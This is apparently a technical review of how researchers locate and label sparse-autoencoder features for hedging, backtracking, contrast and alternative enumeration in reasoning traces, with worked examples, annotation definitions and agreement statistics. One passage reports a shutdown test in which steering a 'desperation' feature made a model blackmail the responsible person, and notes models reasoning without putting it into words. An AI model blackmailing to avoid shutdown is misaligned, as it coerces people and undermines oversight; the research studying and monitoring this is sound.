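# Finding and naming features for hedging, backtracking and contrast in the reasoning of language models

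## Features, reasoning traces, and what it means to locate and name a behaviour

Developers make a reasoning model by training an existing language model, called the base model, to write out its working at length before it answers. This working is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and it is full of phrases such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively". Since 2025, several groups in interpretability, the field that studies the numbers inside a model as it runs, have looked for internal units associated with these phrases. They have named some of the units after behaviours such as uncertainty or backtracking. These names are hard to justify, because a unit can respond to a word such as "wait" without being involved in the behaviour that the word usually signals.

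An invented trace for a small counting problem contains four of these behaviours:

> How many two-digit numbers are divisible by both 4 and 6? I could list them all, use a formula, or find the least common multiple first. The least common multiple is probably 24. That gives 24, 48, 72 and 96, so four numbers. Wait, 12 is divisible by both 4 and 6, so the least common multiple is 12. The multiples of 12 from 12 to 96 make eight numbers. The number 24 is a common multiple too, but it is not the smallest. The answer is eight.

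"Probably" marks hedging, which means expressing doubt about a claim in words. The sentence that opens with "Wait" is backtracking, which means abandoning or reopening an earlier step or answer, here the 24 and the count of four. "But" marks contrast, which sets a statement against an earlier one. The sentence about listing, a formula or the least common multiple is alternative enumeration, which means offering two or more candidate answers, cases or methods. "Wait" is a cue word, meaning that it often accompanies a behaviour. The sentence would still correct the mistake without it, and "passengers wait at platform 12" contains the word but corrects nothing.

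### From text to numbers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes one token at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The computation passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. After each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for every token so far, called the activation at that layer and token. In Llama-3.1-8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. An activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it. The model predicts the next token from the activation at the newest one, so whatever produces "Wait" in the trace is already active at the full stop after "four numbers".

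A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a vector in that space along which some property may vary. If activations lie further along a certain direction in doubtful sentences than in plain ones, the direction carries information about hedging. The difference in means gives a candidate direction with little computation. It is the average activation on examples with a behaviour minus the average on examples without it.

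Reading the 4,096 numbers one by one is not much use, and Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, give the usual explanation. A model represents more properties than it has directions, so the properties overlap and a single number responds to several unrelated things. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to pull the overlapping properties apart. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, use a standard version. An encoder turns the activation $x$, with $n$ numbers, into a much longer list $f$ of $m$ strengths, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

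$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each of the $m$ units is a feature. It has a strength at each token, $f_i$, and a direction that it adds to the rebuilt activation, column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Training adjusts all the weights to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}\rVert_2$$

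The reconstruction term on the left penalizes inaccurate copies of the activation. The sparsity term on the right penalizes each active feature in proportion to its strength. It includes the length of the feature's direction because otherwise the network could lower the penalty without using fewer features, by shrinking its strengths and stretching its directions. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty.

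A toy example illustrates the two terms. Each activation has only two numbers, and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Their encoder weights are (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (2, 2), and only feature 3 has an offset, of −9. Three tokens from the trace, with made-up activations, give the following results.

| Token | Activation | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Rebuilt activation |
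|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "24" | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 | (3, 0) |
| "probably" | (0, 4) | 0 | 4 | 0 | (0, 4) |
| "Wait" | (3, 4) | 0 | 0 | 5 | (3, 4) |

At "Wait", feature 3 has a strength of 2×3 + 2×4 − 9 = 5, while features 1 and 2 come out at −1 and −2, which ReLU sets to zero. Multiplying (0.6, 0.8) by 5 gives (3, 4), an exact reconstruction. Features 1 and 2 could also reconstruct it exactly with strengths 3 and 4, but the sparsity penalty would then be 7λ instead of 5λ, so training tends to give "Wait" its own feature.

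Galichin and colleagues trained a dictionary of 65,536 features on the 4,096-dimensional activations at layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model made by training Llama-3.1-8B on traces from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. About 86 features are active on an average token, and together they account for 68.5% of the variance in the activations. No feature captures the remaining 31.5%, so no feature label can describe it.

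Training also leaves the features without names. *Position* (2025), a paper on what sparse autoencoders are good for, defines a feature as one of the numbers that represent an input, and a concept as a quality that the input may or may not have. To connect the two, a researcher or another language model usually looks at the feature's top activations, the passages on which it responds most strongly, and writes a short description, called a label. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, presents features for the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 in this way. It shows a few hand-picked, numbered features and claims that many of them reconstruct behaviours such as backtracking.

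Four more tools recur in this work. In steering, researchers add or subtract a direction while the model writes and see how the text changes. Ablation sets a feature's strength to zero and leaves the rest of the computation alone, so any difference afterwards comes from that feature. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to predict a property of the text, such as whether the next sentence backtracks. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that can span two models at once, with one shared list of strengths and a separate direction in each model for every feature. If a feature's direction is close to zero in the base model and long in the reasoning model, the extra training may have added that feature.

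### Locating and naming

Calling feature 3 in the toy example "the backtracking feature" could mean that it tracks backtracking. Its strength would then rise where a trace goes back on a step and stay low elsewhere, including on text that nobody used to find the feature. Locating a behaviour means finding something that tracks it in this way, whether a single feature, a group of features, a direction or a probe. This doesn't explain why the strength rises.

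Naming a feature is a stronger claim than locating it. To call feature 3 "backtracking" is to state both what it responds to and what it does. Liu and Deng insist on treating these as separate questions, since the encoder weights determine when a feature switches on, the decoder weights determine what it adds to the model's computation, and the two need not match. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave features of Google's Gemma 2 models two scores. The input score measured whether a feature fires on the words that its direction points to, and the output score measured whether amplifying the feature makes the model more likely to write those words. Few features scored high on both. In the first half of the layers, input scores were high and output scores were near zero, and in the last third the pattern reversed.

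A label can describe a feature's top activations correctly and still mislead about what the feature does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that fire on the word "green", have similar top activations and raise the probability of green-related words, so anyone labelling them from top activations would call both "green". When asked for the colour of grass, the model answers "Green". Suppressing one feature changed this answer to "Red". Suppressing the other left it unchanged, but on a question about the hexadecimal colour code for green, the model gave the code for blue.

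Reasoning features are also hard to name because of the layers where researchers look for them. Using only the weights, Liu and Deng tested whether features of Llama-3.1-8B align with particular words. Almost no features align with input words after the first third of the layers, and the share that align with output words rises slowly to just over half at the last layer. Galichin and colleagues trained their dictionary on layer 19, which falls after input alignment fades and before output alignment peaks. Most features there probably align with no single input or output word, so researchers cannot name them from the weights alone and have to rely on text and interventions.

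### Three readings of a feature that fires at "Wait"

If a feature's top activations all cluster around the word "Wait" in traces like the one above, at least three explanations are possible. The feature may detect the word. It may help predict the next word, either by firing one token early and raising the probability of "Wait", or by firing on "Wait" and raising the probability of the comma or "but" that tends to follow. Or it may represent reconsideration, and be active whenever the model is turning back on an earlier step, with "Wait" as one sign of this. Common methods for collecting candidate features do not distinguish between these explanations. Galichin and colleagues, for instance, count a feature's activity from two tokens before a cue word to three tokens after it, a window wide enough to include all three kinds of feature.

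The accounts differ on a passage that reconsiders without using the word "Wait". For example, "The number 12 is also divisible by both 4 and 6, so the least common multiple is 12" could replace the "Wait" sentence and make the same correction.

| Reading | "Passengers wait at platform 12" | The reworded correction | If researchers ablate the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the word | Fires at "wait" | Silent | The model still writes "Wait" as often |
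| Prepares the word | May fire at "Passengers", if "wait" is a likely next word | Fires on the full stop before the sentence, silent within it | "Wait" becomes rarer; corrections may continue in other words |
| Carries a state of reconsidering | Silent | Active while the correction is under way | Corrections become rarer, however the model words them |

The comparison in the middle row can mislead. An activation never depends on later text, so rewording the sentence that starts with "Wait" by hand doesn't change activations on the full stop before it. A feature that only prepares "Wait" will fire on that full stop in both versions, which could be mistaken for proof that the feature doesn't depend on the word. The comparison has to use the tokens after the change, or else unedited passages in which the model backtracked when "Wait" was never a likely next word.

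Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that the sparsity penalty gives a reason to expect word detectors. They model an activation during reasoning as a fixed cue, such as the presence of "wait", plus a part that varies with the phrasing and the steps and is spread over many directions. The penalty removes any component smaller than $\lambda/2$ and shrinks the rest by that amount. If the cue has size 1, the varied part has the same overall size spread over 100 directions, and $\lambda = 0.5$, the cue survives at 0.75. Each component of the varied part is typically about 0.1, below the cut-off of 0.25, and their formula implies that at most about 1.4% of that part's energy remains. They acknowledge that the model is simplified, and it shows a tendency of the method without proving that any given feature is a word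 detector. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) describes a related bias in the usual training objective, which reconstructs each token's activation separately and so favours surface features over meanings that extend across a passage.

Ma and colleagues therefore set a strict standard for a genuine reasoning feature. It must not activate on ordinary text that contains phrases typical of reasoning, and it must still activate when someone paraphrases the reasoning without changing its logic. They acknowledge that even if no feature in the dictionary meets this standard, a model may well have a state of reconsidering, because a behaviour may be spread over many features or take a form that no single feature captures.

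Some evidence supports the other two readings too. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) studied features active on the token just before "wait" and amplified the 50 that most promoted the word. Many of these quickly made the model write "WaitWait" over and over, and subtracting them made the word disappear. The researchers' best guess is that these features simply help produce the word.

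The best early evidence for a state of reconsidering comes from Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. They computed a difference in means from activations 8 to 13 tokens before a backtrack, roughly the start of the preceding sentence. Adding that direction to the reasoning model made it backtrack more, although the direction does not itself point towards "wait" or "but". However, the direction is present across much of the trace, and they found backtracks where it was absent and stretches where it was present without backtracking, so it influences backtracking but does not show where it happens. They also measured the effect of steering by the share of "wait" and "hmm" in the output, so their measure still relies on cue words.

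The word "wait" can appear without the model revising its reasoning, and a model can change its answer without writing the word. *Oops, Wait* (2026) separates a "wait" that comes before the model's probability for its answer jumps, and usually extends or revises the reasoning, from one that comes afterwards and mostly introduces a double-check. The "wait" in the counting trace is of the revising kind, but a word detector would also have fired if the model had written "Wait, let me double-check" after reaching eight. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 reinforcement learning runs (training by reward for correct answers) on base models that did not use "wait". Accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 points, and in 17 of the runs the word stayed below 0.05 occurrences per thousand tokens. Better answers don't prove that these models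 reconsider. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) gives more direct evidence from models that reason in internal steps and write no text, and so cannot use cue words. In 32% of instances, one answer led for at least three steps in a row and then gave way to another, which led for at least three and became the final answer.

### Why the names matter

Demand for monitoring models through named features is growing because written reasoning has become a less reliable guide to what models do. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting the reasoning into words, and gives this as a reason to build monitors that inspect activations directly. Such monitors need accurate feature labels. Anthropic encountered misleading labels in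 a test where an AI assistant learns that it faces shutdown and has the means to blackmail the person responsible. Judging by the usual descriptions, several features seemed to be about desperation. Amplifying one of them made Claude Haiku 4.5, which normally refuses, commit the blackmail, but amplifying any of the others had no effect. A monitor built on one of the others would have tracked the wrong feature despite its label. Similarly, a feature labelled "backtracking" that in fact detects "wait" adds nothing to a text search for the word, and misses cases where a model reconsiders without writing it.

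## Defining and labelling hedging, backtracking, contrast and alternative enumeration in text

To check whether a feature tracks backtracking or only the word "wait", researchers need passages that people have labelled by behaviour. The labellers need definitions that two people would apply in the same way, and one-line definitions are too vague for that. For example, if backtracking means reopening an answer, it is unclear whether a model backtracks when it writes "let me double-check" and then confirms its answer.

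### Working definitions

A working definition adds a question for annotators to ask about each passage, with examples of what counts, what nearly counts and what only looks similar. The table gives a working definition for each behaviour. The example sentences are invented, and many are about counting the two-digit numbers divisible by both 4 and 6.

| Behaviour | Question for the annotator | Clear case | Borderline case | Look-alike |
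|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Does the wording weaken a claim that the trace makes? | "The least common multiple is probably 24." | "I think 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024." | "The die may land on any number from 1 to 6." |
| Backtracking | Which earlier step, plan or answer does the passage drop or reopen? | "Wait, 12 is divisible by both 4 and 6, so the least common multiple is 12." | "Let me double-check the eight," and then the same answer again | "Wait, 24 is a multiple of 8 as well," when nothing earlier depends on it |
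| Contrast | Does one statement limit or oppose another? | "24 is a common multiple too, but it is not the smallest." | "But let me double-check." | "All but two of the numbers are even." |
| Alternative enumeration | Does the passage offer two or more options that the trace has yet to choose between or work through? | "I could list them all, use a formula, or find the least common multiple first." | "So x = 2 or x = −2." | "Count the numbers divisible by 4 or by 6." |

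Published annotation guides help with borderline cases. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) split reasoning traces into short steps and labelled the role of each step and the relations between steps. They warn annotators that models sometimes write "I think that" or "Wait" in front of a plain fact, and they count a step as a comment on the reasoning only if the trace stays logically complete without it. If a calculation uses 1,024, the trace needs the sentence that supplies the number, so "I think 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024" counts as a fact despite the "I think". A study of wording that expresses doubt might still want to include such sentences. It is safest to label them separately, so that researchers can later check whether a feature fires on them.

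Lee and colleagues use two relations for double-checking, one for a step that starts a check and another for a step that contradicts or corrects an earlier one. The label "backtracking" can cover both, as long as the annotation preserves the distinction by recording whether anything changed.

How to label "So x = 2 or x = −2" depends on what comes next. The sentence lists options if the trace goes on to work through both values, but reports two solutions if the calculation ends there. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same example for a category called branching, which means splitting a problem into cases and analysing each one. An annotator has to read ahead to choose the label, but an activation depends only on earlier text. Even a perfect feature for alternative enumeration could therefore disagree with a careful annotator on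 such sentences.

The hardest distinction to make is between alternative enumeration and backtracking. Lee and colleagues treat "Alternatively, maybe I can think in terms of permutations with restrictions" as the start of backtracking. They also apply the backtracking relation to two plans about a swimming pool, where the model first considers factors such as temperature and then adds that the pool might be open to the atmosphere. The second plan doesn't replace the first, so by the question in the table the pair is enumeration. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, ask whether four suggested approaches in a row count as four backtracks, one or none. By the table's question they count as none, unless the model had started on one approach and given it up.

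One sentence can also belong to several categories. For example, "Alternatively, maybe it is 12" hedges and may also backtrack. Annotators should answer a separate yes-or-no question for each behaviour instead of choosing one label.

Existing studies define these categories so differently that one sentence can receive different labels. The correction from 24 to 12 contains "wait", which Ward and colleagues count as a sign of backtracking. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) lists "wait" under reflection and reserves backtracking for phrases such as "alternatively" and "another way". Roytburg and colleagues exclude minor arithmetic corrections, which might rule the sentence out. Two papers that both report a backtracking feature may therefore be describing different behaviours.

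### Keywords, judges and changes of answer

The simplest way to label a behaviour is to count cue words. Ward and colleagues used such a count when they tested steering, so they checked how well it matched other ways of labelling. On traces for 300 questions in basic logic, geometry and probability, they searched each sentence for "wait" and compared the hits with the sentences OpenAI's GPT-4o had labelled as backtracking. GPT-4o had given that label to 63% of the hits, and the hits included 65% of all the sentences it had labelled that way. The researchers also judged the hits themselves and found that about 83% were real backtracking. Part of the disagreement with GPT-4o arose because it had given some backtracking sentences other labels, such as uncertainty estimation.

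The 83% covers only sentences that contain "wait", so it doesn't measure how much backtracking a keyword search misses. About 35% of the sentences GPT-4o labelled as backtracking did not contain "wait".

Steering made counting "wait" a less reliable way to measure backtracking. Without steering, sentences containing "wait" and sentences GPT-4o labelled as backtracking were almost equally common. At the strongest setting, GPT-4o labelled only 48% of the "wait" sentences as backtracking, and judging from the figures, there were about a third more "wait" sentences than backtracking sentences. A keyword count would therefore have overstated how much backtracking the steering added.

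A language model that labels text, usually called a judge, can in principle recognize a correction in any wording, but how well it does so depends on its instructions. In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, the judge receives a single step with no surrounding text. "The number 12 is also divisible by both 4 and 6, so the least common multiple is 12" would look like ordinary deduction to this judge, because only the earlier claim that it was 24 makes the sentence a correction. Roytburg and colleagues give their judge the whole trace, but their prompt lists "wait", "but" and "alternatively" as signs of backtracking, so the judge may partly repeat a keyword search. Jeong and colleagues gave their human annotators up to 400 tokens of context and told them to label what a passage does in the reasoning, whatever its wording, an instruction that would also suit a judge.

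The third way is to track the model's preferred answer instead of its text. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* studies a model with 3.5 billion parameters that writes no reasoning. The model passes its activations repeatedly through the same block of layers, and it can answer after any pass because the number of passes varied during training. The researchers recorded its probabilities for four answer options after each of 30 passes. They counted a run as backtracking if one option led for at least three passes in a row, and another later did the same and became the final answer. The model backtracked in 32% of runs on 260 questions with plausible wrong options. For example, when asked what starfish are classified as, it first settled on fish and then switched to echinoderm. In 72% of the reversals, the abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to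 the question, and in 52% the new answer was correct.

Cue words cannot distort this measure, so it is a useful check on the other two. However, the study covers only one small model and multiple-choice questions, and the rate depends on the choice of a three-pass minimum. The measure also does not count cases where a model reconsiders its answer and keeps it. It has no equivalent for hedging, contrast or alternative enumeration, which are partly or wholly matters of wording. Ordinary reasoning models do not allow such an exact reading after every sentence, although *Oops, Wait* shows that researchers can follow a model's probability for its answer along a written trace.

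### How well annotators agree

Whoever does the labelling, a second labeller should check a sample of it. The simplest summary is raw agreement, the share of passages that both labelled in the same way. It overstates reliability because two labellers who guess will also agree on many passages, especially if one label is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

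Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each labeller assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how models evaluate sources, has counts that show the difference between raw agreement and kappa. A person and a judge each decided whether 100 reasoning traces endorsed a source's claim. Both answered yes for 87 traces and no for 8, and only the judge answered yes for the other 5, so raw agreement is 95%. But the person answered yes 87% of the time and the judge 92%, so they would agree by chance on 0.87 × 0.92 + 0.13 × 0.08, or about 81%, of the traces. Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81), or about 0.74.

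The gap is wider for rare behaviours, and Ward and colleagues found backtracking in fewer than 2% of sentences. If the rate were exactly 2%, their unsteered figures would imply that the keyword search and GPT-4o agree on about 98.6% of sentences, with a kappa of about 0.63. A labeller that never marked backtracking would agree with GPT-4o on 98% of sentences, with a kappa of 0.

This is why the agreement figures in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* are hard to interpret. The methods compared included three judges and a keyword search, and every pair agreed on more than 85% of steps, but the paper reports no kappa. Its three labels are reflection, backtracking and "others". If two methods each put 90% of steps in "others" and split the rest evenly between the other two labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.19.

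Jeong and colleagues checked their labels more carefully. They had GPT-5 divide traces into spans and label each with one of eight operations, as the basis for probes on activations. Seven people then labelled a sample of 84 spans, three people to each, with at most 12 spans per label so that no label dominated. All three people agreed on 50 spans (59.5%), and at least two agreed on 81. Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two labellers, was 0.666. These figures imply that an average pair of people agreed on roughly 72% of spans, where chance would give about 16%. GPT-5 matched the human majority on 64 spans (76.2%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.715, so it agreed with the majority about as often as people agreed with one another.

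Those eight operations include recalling a formula, doing arithmetic and stating the final answer, but none is hedging, backtracking, contrast or alternative enumeration. The wider scheme includes branching and error detection, but both were rare. In the traces from one model, Qwen3-8B, GPT-5 found 183 branching spans and 161 error-detection spans, against 3,331 for arithmetic. The human annotators also labelled spans that GPT-5 had already marked out, so the study did not test whether they would agree on where an operation starts and ends.

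Agreement on backtracking depends on how detailed the question is. Roytburg and colleagues compared their judge with people on 60 traces. Kappa was 0.712 for whether a trace contained any backtracking, but 0.234 for the exact number of backtracks. Work on features needs the position of each backtrack, which is even harder to agree on. Doubt is also hard to label, and in *Trust, but Don't Verify* kappa was only 0.46 for whether a trace questioned a source. The judge missed 11 cases that the person had marked, typically subtle caveats and mild scepticism, and marked 8 that the person had not.

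Annotators can agree more closely when they follow a detailed guide. Lee and colleagues reached 0.89 for the role of each step and 0.92 for the relations between steps on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Their annotators started from steps that one person had already cut, which removed one source of disagreement. Language models did nearly as well on roles, but the best scored only 0.65 on relations, where 1 is a perfect match with the human annotation. Correcting a step and abandoning a plan are both relations, so a language model's labels for backtracking need more checking than its labels for steps such as arithmetic.

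### Cue words without a new answer

Good labels also let researchers measure how often the usual words appear without the behaviour. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) did this for answers in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. They collected 9,424 traces from three 32-billion-parameter models on five sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. In each trace they looked for answer proposals, which are sentences that arrive at an answer and after which the model could plausibly stop. "Let me make sure 12 is correct" is not a proposal, and neither is "maybe the answer is 12", unless the sentence goes on to settle on 12.

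Between 84% and 89% of the traces contained only one distinct proposed answer, but it appeared five to nine times on average. The researchers also counted how often the next word after a proposal was one of seven cue words: "wait", "but", "however", "hmm", "alternatively", "maybe" and "another".

| Model | Traces with one distinct answer | Average proposals in those traces | Cue word after an earlier proposal | Cue word after the last proposal |
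|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 84.4% | 8.6 | 60.6% | 1.6% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 89.3% | 6.0 | 52.2% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 87.6% | 4.7 | 61.8% | 1.9% |

More than half of the earlier proposed answers are immediately followed by a cue word, and in most traces the model then proposes the same answer again. Searching for "wait" after a proposed answer would therefore mostly find re-checks rather than backtracking. *First Try Matters* (2025) also finds that most reflections reaffirm an existing answer, and that models reflect more on easy mathematics problems than on hard ones.

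The count of distinct answers can be too low. The judge found only 79% of the proposals that the researchers had marked by hand in mathematics traces, and a missed proposal could contain a different answer. The definition also leaves out hedged guesses and corrections within the working, which are common. Lee and colleagues counted an average of 19.1 checks per trace on steps in the middle of the reasoning, compared with 6.1 on final answers, and corrected steps were more likely to be right than the originals. A trace with one distinct answer can therefore contain a lot of real backtracking. Cheng and colleagues' result applies to the "wait" that follows a proposed answer, and a "wait" in the middle of a calculation may well mark a correction.

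A model can also express doubt without backtracking. Cheng and colleagues noticed traces in which the model remarks on how long it has spent but settles on an answer without revisiting its earlier reasoning.

### Building a labelled set

Researchers should split their data by problem, so that no problem appears both in the examples used to find a feature and in those used to test it. Traces for the same problem share numbers, phrases and often mistakes, and a probe can score well by recognizing them. Splitting by trace is not enough when a problem has several traces. Cheng and colleagues kept all the proposals from a trace together but sampled four traces per problem, so the same problem could still appear in both sets. Jeong and colleagues intended to split by question but found 14 of 608 questions in both sets for Qwen3-8B, because some questions had several traces.

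The set also needs passages where the behaviour occurs without its cue word, and passages where the word occurs without the behaviour. A keyword search easily finds the second kind, but backtracking without "wait" is harder to find. If 2% of sentences backtrack and about 35% of those lack the word, a random sample of 1,000 sentences contains only about seven examples. A practical method is to have a judge shortlist candidates, using a prompt that lists no cue words, and then have people confirm them with the preceding text in view. Rewriting corrections by hand can add more examples, but only the tokens after the edit are useful for the comparison.

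Finally, researchers should set aside part of the labelled set until the definitions, prompts and features are fixed. *BiasTrace* (2026), which links patterns in reasoning to biased answers, is a good example. The researchers refined their definitions on 12 traces, used 21 others to choose a judge and its prompt, and kept 86 for the final evaluation. They dropped two labels on which kappa stayed below 0.3. Cheng and colleagues adjusted their judge's prompts on 60 hand-labelled traces and then reported its accuracy on the same traces, so the judge probably does somewhat worse on new ones. Researchers must also keep the reserved passages out of the search for features, because a feature chosen for firing on certain passages will fire on them again in the test.

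## Finding candidate features

A dictionary of 65,536 features is too large to read through, so researchers score every feature and study only the one or two hundred with the highest scores. A feature with a low score never gets a name, however well it tracks a behaviour. Work on reasoning has mostly used two kinds of score. One compares how strongly a feature activates on two sets of texts, and the other measures how much of its activity falls near words from a list.

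### Comparing two sets of texts

Ma and colleagues rank features by Cohen's d, a standard measure of the distance between two groups. They sampled 1,000 reasoning traces and 1,000 texts from the Pile, a large collection of general text, and cut them into pieces of 64 tokens. For each piece they recorded a feature's highest strength at any token. The score of feature $i$ is the gap between the two averages, in units of the spread within the groups:

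$$d_i = \frac{\bar a_i^{R} - \bar a_i^{N}}{s_i}, \qquad s_i^2 = \frac{(n_R-1)(s_i^{R})^2 + (n_N-1)(s_i^{N})^2}{n_R+n_N-2}$$

Here $\bar a$ is the average of those highest strengths, $s^R$ and $s^N$ are the standard deviations, $n$ is the number of pieces, and $R$ and $N$ stand for reasoning and non-reasoning text. Suppose a feature peaks at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 on five reasoning pieces and at 0, 0, 2, 4 and 4 on five non-reasoning pieces. The averages are 4 and 2, and the variances are 10 and 4. Because the groups are the same size, the pooled variance is the average of the two variances, 7, and d is 2/√7, or about 0.76.

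Ma and colleagues kept the top 100 features in each dictionary. In the dictionary that Galichin and colleagues trained, these features had an average Cohen's d of 0.675 on mathematics traces and 0.781 on traces about general questions. Statisticians usually call a d of 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

On one model, Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, they also tried two other rankings. One pairs every reasoning piece with every ordinary piece and counts how often the feature peaks higher on the reasoning piece. In the example this happens in 15 of 25 pairs, or 60%. The other compares how often the feature is active at all in each set. All three rankings picked largely the same features, so the choice of statistic seems to matter little. The top 100 features by pair count averaged only about 67%, which means no single feature separates reasoning from ordinary text very well.

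Cohen's d puts rare behaviours at a disadvantage. If a feature fires with the same strength on a share $p$ of the reasoning pieces and never on ordinary ones, it scores roughly $\sqrt{2p/(1-p)}$ when the two groups are the same size. Ward and colleagues found backtracking in fewer than 2% of sentences, so if a 64-token piece holds three or four sentences, at most about 7% of the pieces contain any. A feature that detected backtracking perfectly would then score at most about 0.39. That is well under the average of the top 100, so features for mathematical notation or the general tone of a trace could keep it off the list.

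The choice of texts matters more than the choice of statistic. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) compared good reasoning with bad, which looks like a better contrast. They took 2,000 answers from a public collection of reinforcement learning runs, half with high rewards and half with low ones, and trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for them. They then selected the features that best distinguished the two groups. The silhouette score was 0.79 on these features and 0.005 on all the features together. This score is near 1 when examples lie much closer to their own group than to the other, and near 0 when the groups overlap.

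They then looked for a simpler explanation and found that the features had mostly separated finished answers from unfinished ones. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the good answers and 69% of the bad ones, and the typical good answer was more than twice as long as the typical bad one. A classifier that used only word and phrase counts ranked a good answer above a bad one in 83% of pairs. Another that used only the length, the presence of a box and whether the reasoning section had ended properly did so in 70% of pairs, though this figure varied a lot between splits of the data.

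Nagilla and colleagues also ran the analysis with an existing autoencoder for the same model, trained on ordinary text. None of its features separated the groups. The clean separation had depended on training an autoencoder on the same 2,000 answers and then selecting features for the difference being measured.

A safer contrast uses passages that differ in little besides the behaviour. With a labelled set, researchers can compare sentences that backtrack with other sentences from the same traces. This removes differences in subject and style. It also removes the penalty for features that fire rarely, because a perfect detector now fires on nearly every example in one group. The cue word is still a confound, because backtracking sentences contain "wait" far more often than their neighbours do.

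### Scoring activity around ten words

Galichin and colleagues built their score, ReasonScore, around cue words. Using problems that had both a formal worked solution and a DeepSeek-R1 trace, they ranked words by how much more often each appeared in the traces than in the solutions. After dropping words that are common in books, they chose ten by hand: "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another". They kept "but" even though it exceeds their threshold for common words, and they counted "but" and "another" only when capitalized, because the lowercase forms mostly appear outside reasoning.

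A feature's activity counts as near a word if it falls in the window from two tokens before the word to three after it. Let $\mu_i^{\text{in}}$ be the average strength of feature $i$ inside these windows and $\mu_i^{\text{out}}$ its average everywhere else. Dividing each by the total over all features gives the feature's share of the dictionary's activity:

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{\text{in}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{in}}}\,H_i^{\,0.7} \;-\; \frac{\mu_i^{\text{out}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{out}}}, \qquad H_i = -\frac{1}{\log 10}\sum_{r} p_i(r)\log p_i(r)$$

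The entropy term $H_i$ measures how evenly the feature's strength is spread over the ten words. To compute it, the researchers take the feature's average strength around each word $r$ and divide by the sum of the ten averages, which gives $p_i(r)$. $H_i$ is 1 if the feature is equally strong around all ten words and 0 if it responds to only one. The exponent 0.7 softens the penalty, and the researchers describe this value as a reasonable default that needs further testing.

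As an example, take four invented features that each have 0.4% of the dictionary's activity near the listed words and 0.1% elsewhere.

| The feature is equally strong around | $H$ | $H^{0.7}$ | ReasonScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| "wait" only | 0 | 0 | −0.10% |
| "maybe" and "perhaps" | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.07% |
| "alternatively", "another", "maybe" and "perhaps" | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.18% |
| all ten words | 1 | 1 | 0.30% |

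The researchers added the entropy term to penalize features that respond to only a few of the words, and a feature that detects only "wait" does score below zero. But the list mixes words of doubt, contrast, reconsideration and conclusion, so a feature that responded only to doubt would also lose most of its score. The highest-scoring features are active around both "therefore" and "perhaps", which suggests that they respond to something like the informal style of a trace more than to any one of the behaviours.

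### From 200 candidates to 46 names

The best-known attempt to find reasoning features this way is a study by Galichin and colleagues, which first appeared in March 2025 and was published in 2026 at AAAI, a large AI conference. They trained their autoencoder on 1 billion tokens, half from real conversations with chatbots and half from OpenThoughts, a collection of DeepSeek-R1 traces. They then computed ReasonScore on 10 million tokens of OpenThoughts text and kept the top 0.3% of features, about 200. They chose this cut-off partly because 200 features are few enough for people to read. It isn't a natural boundary, since the scores were still falling at that point.

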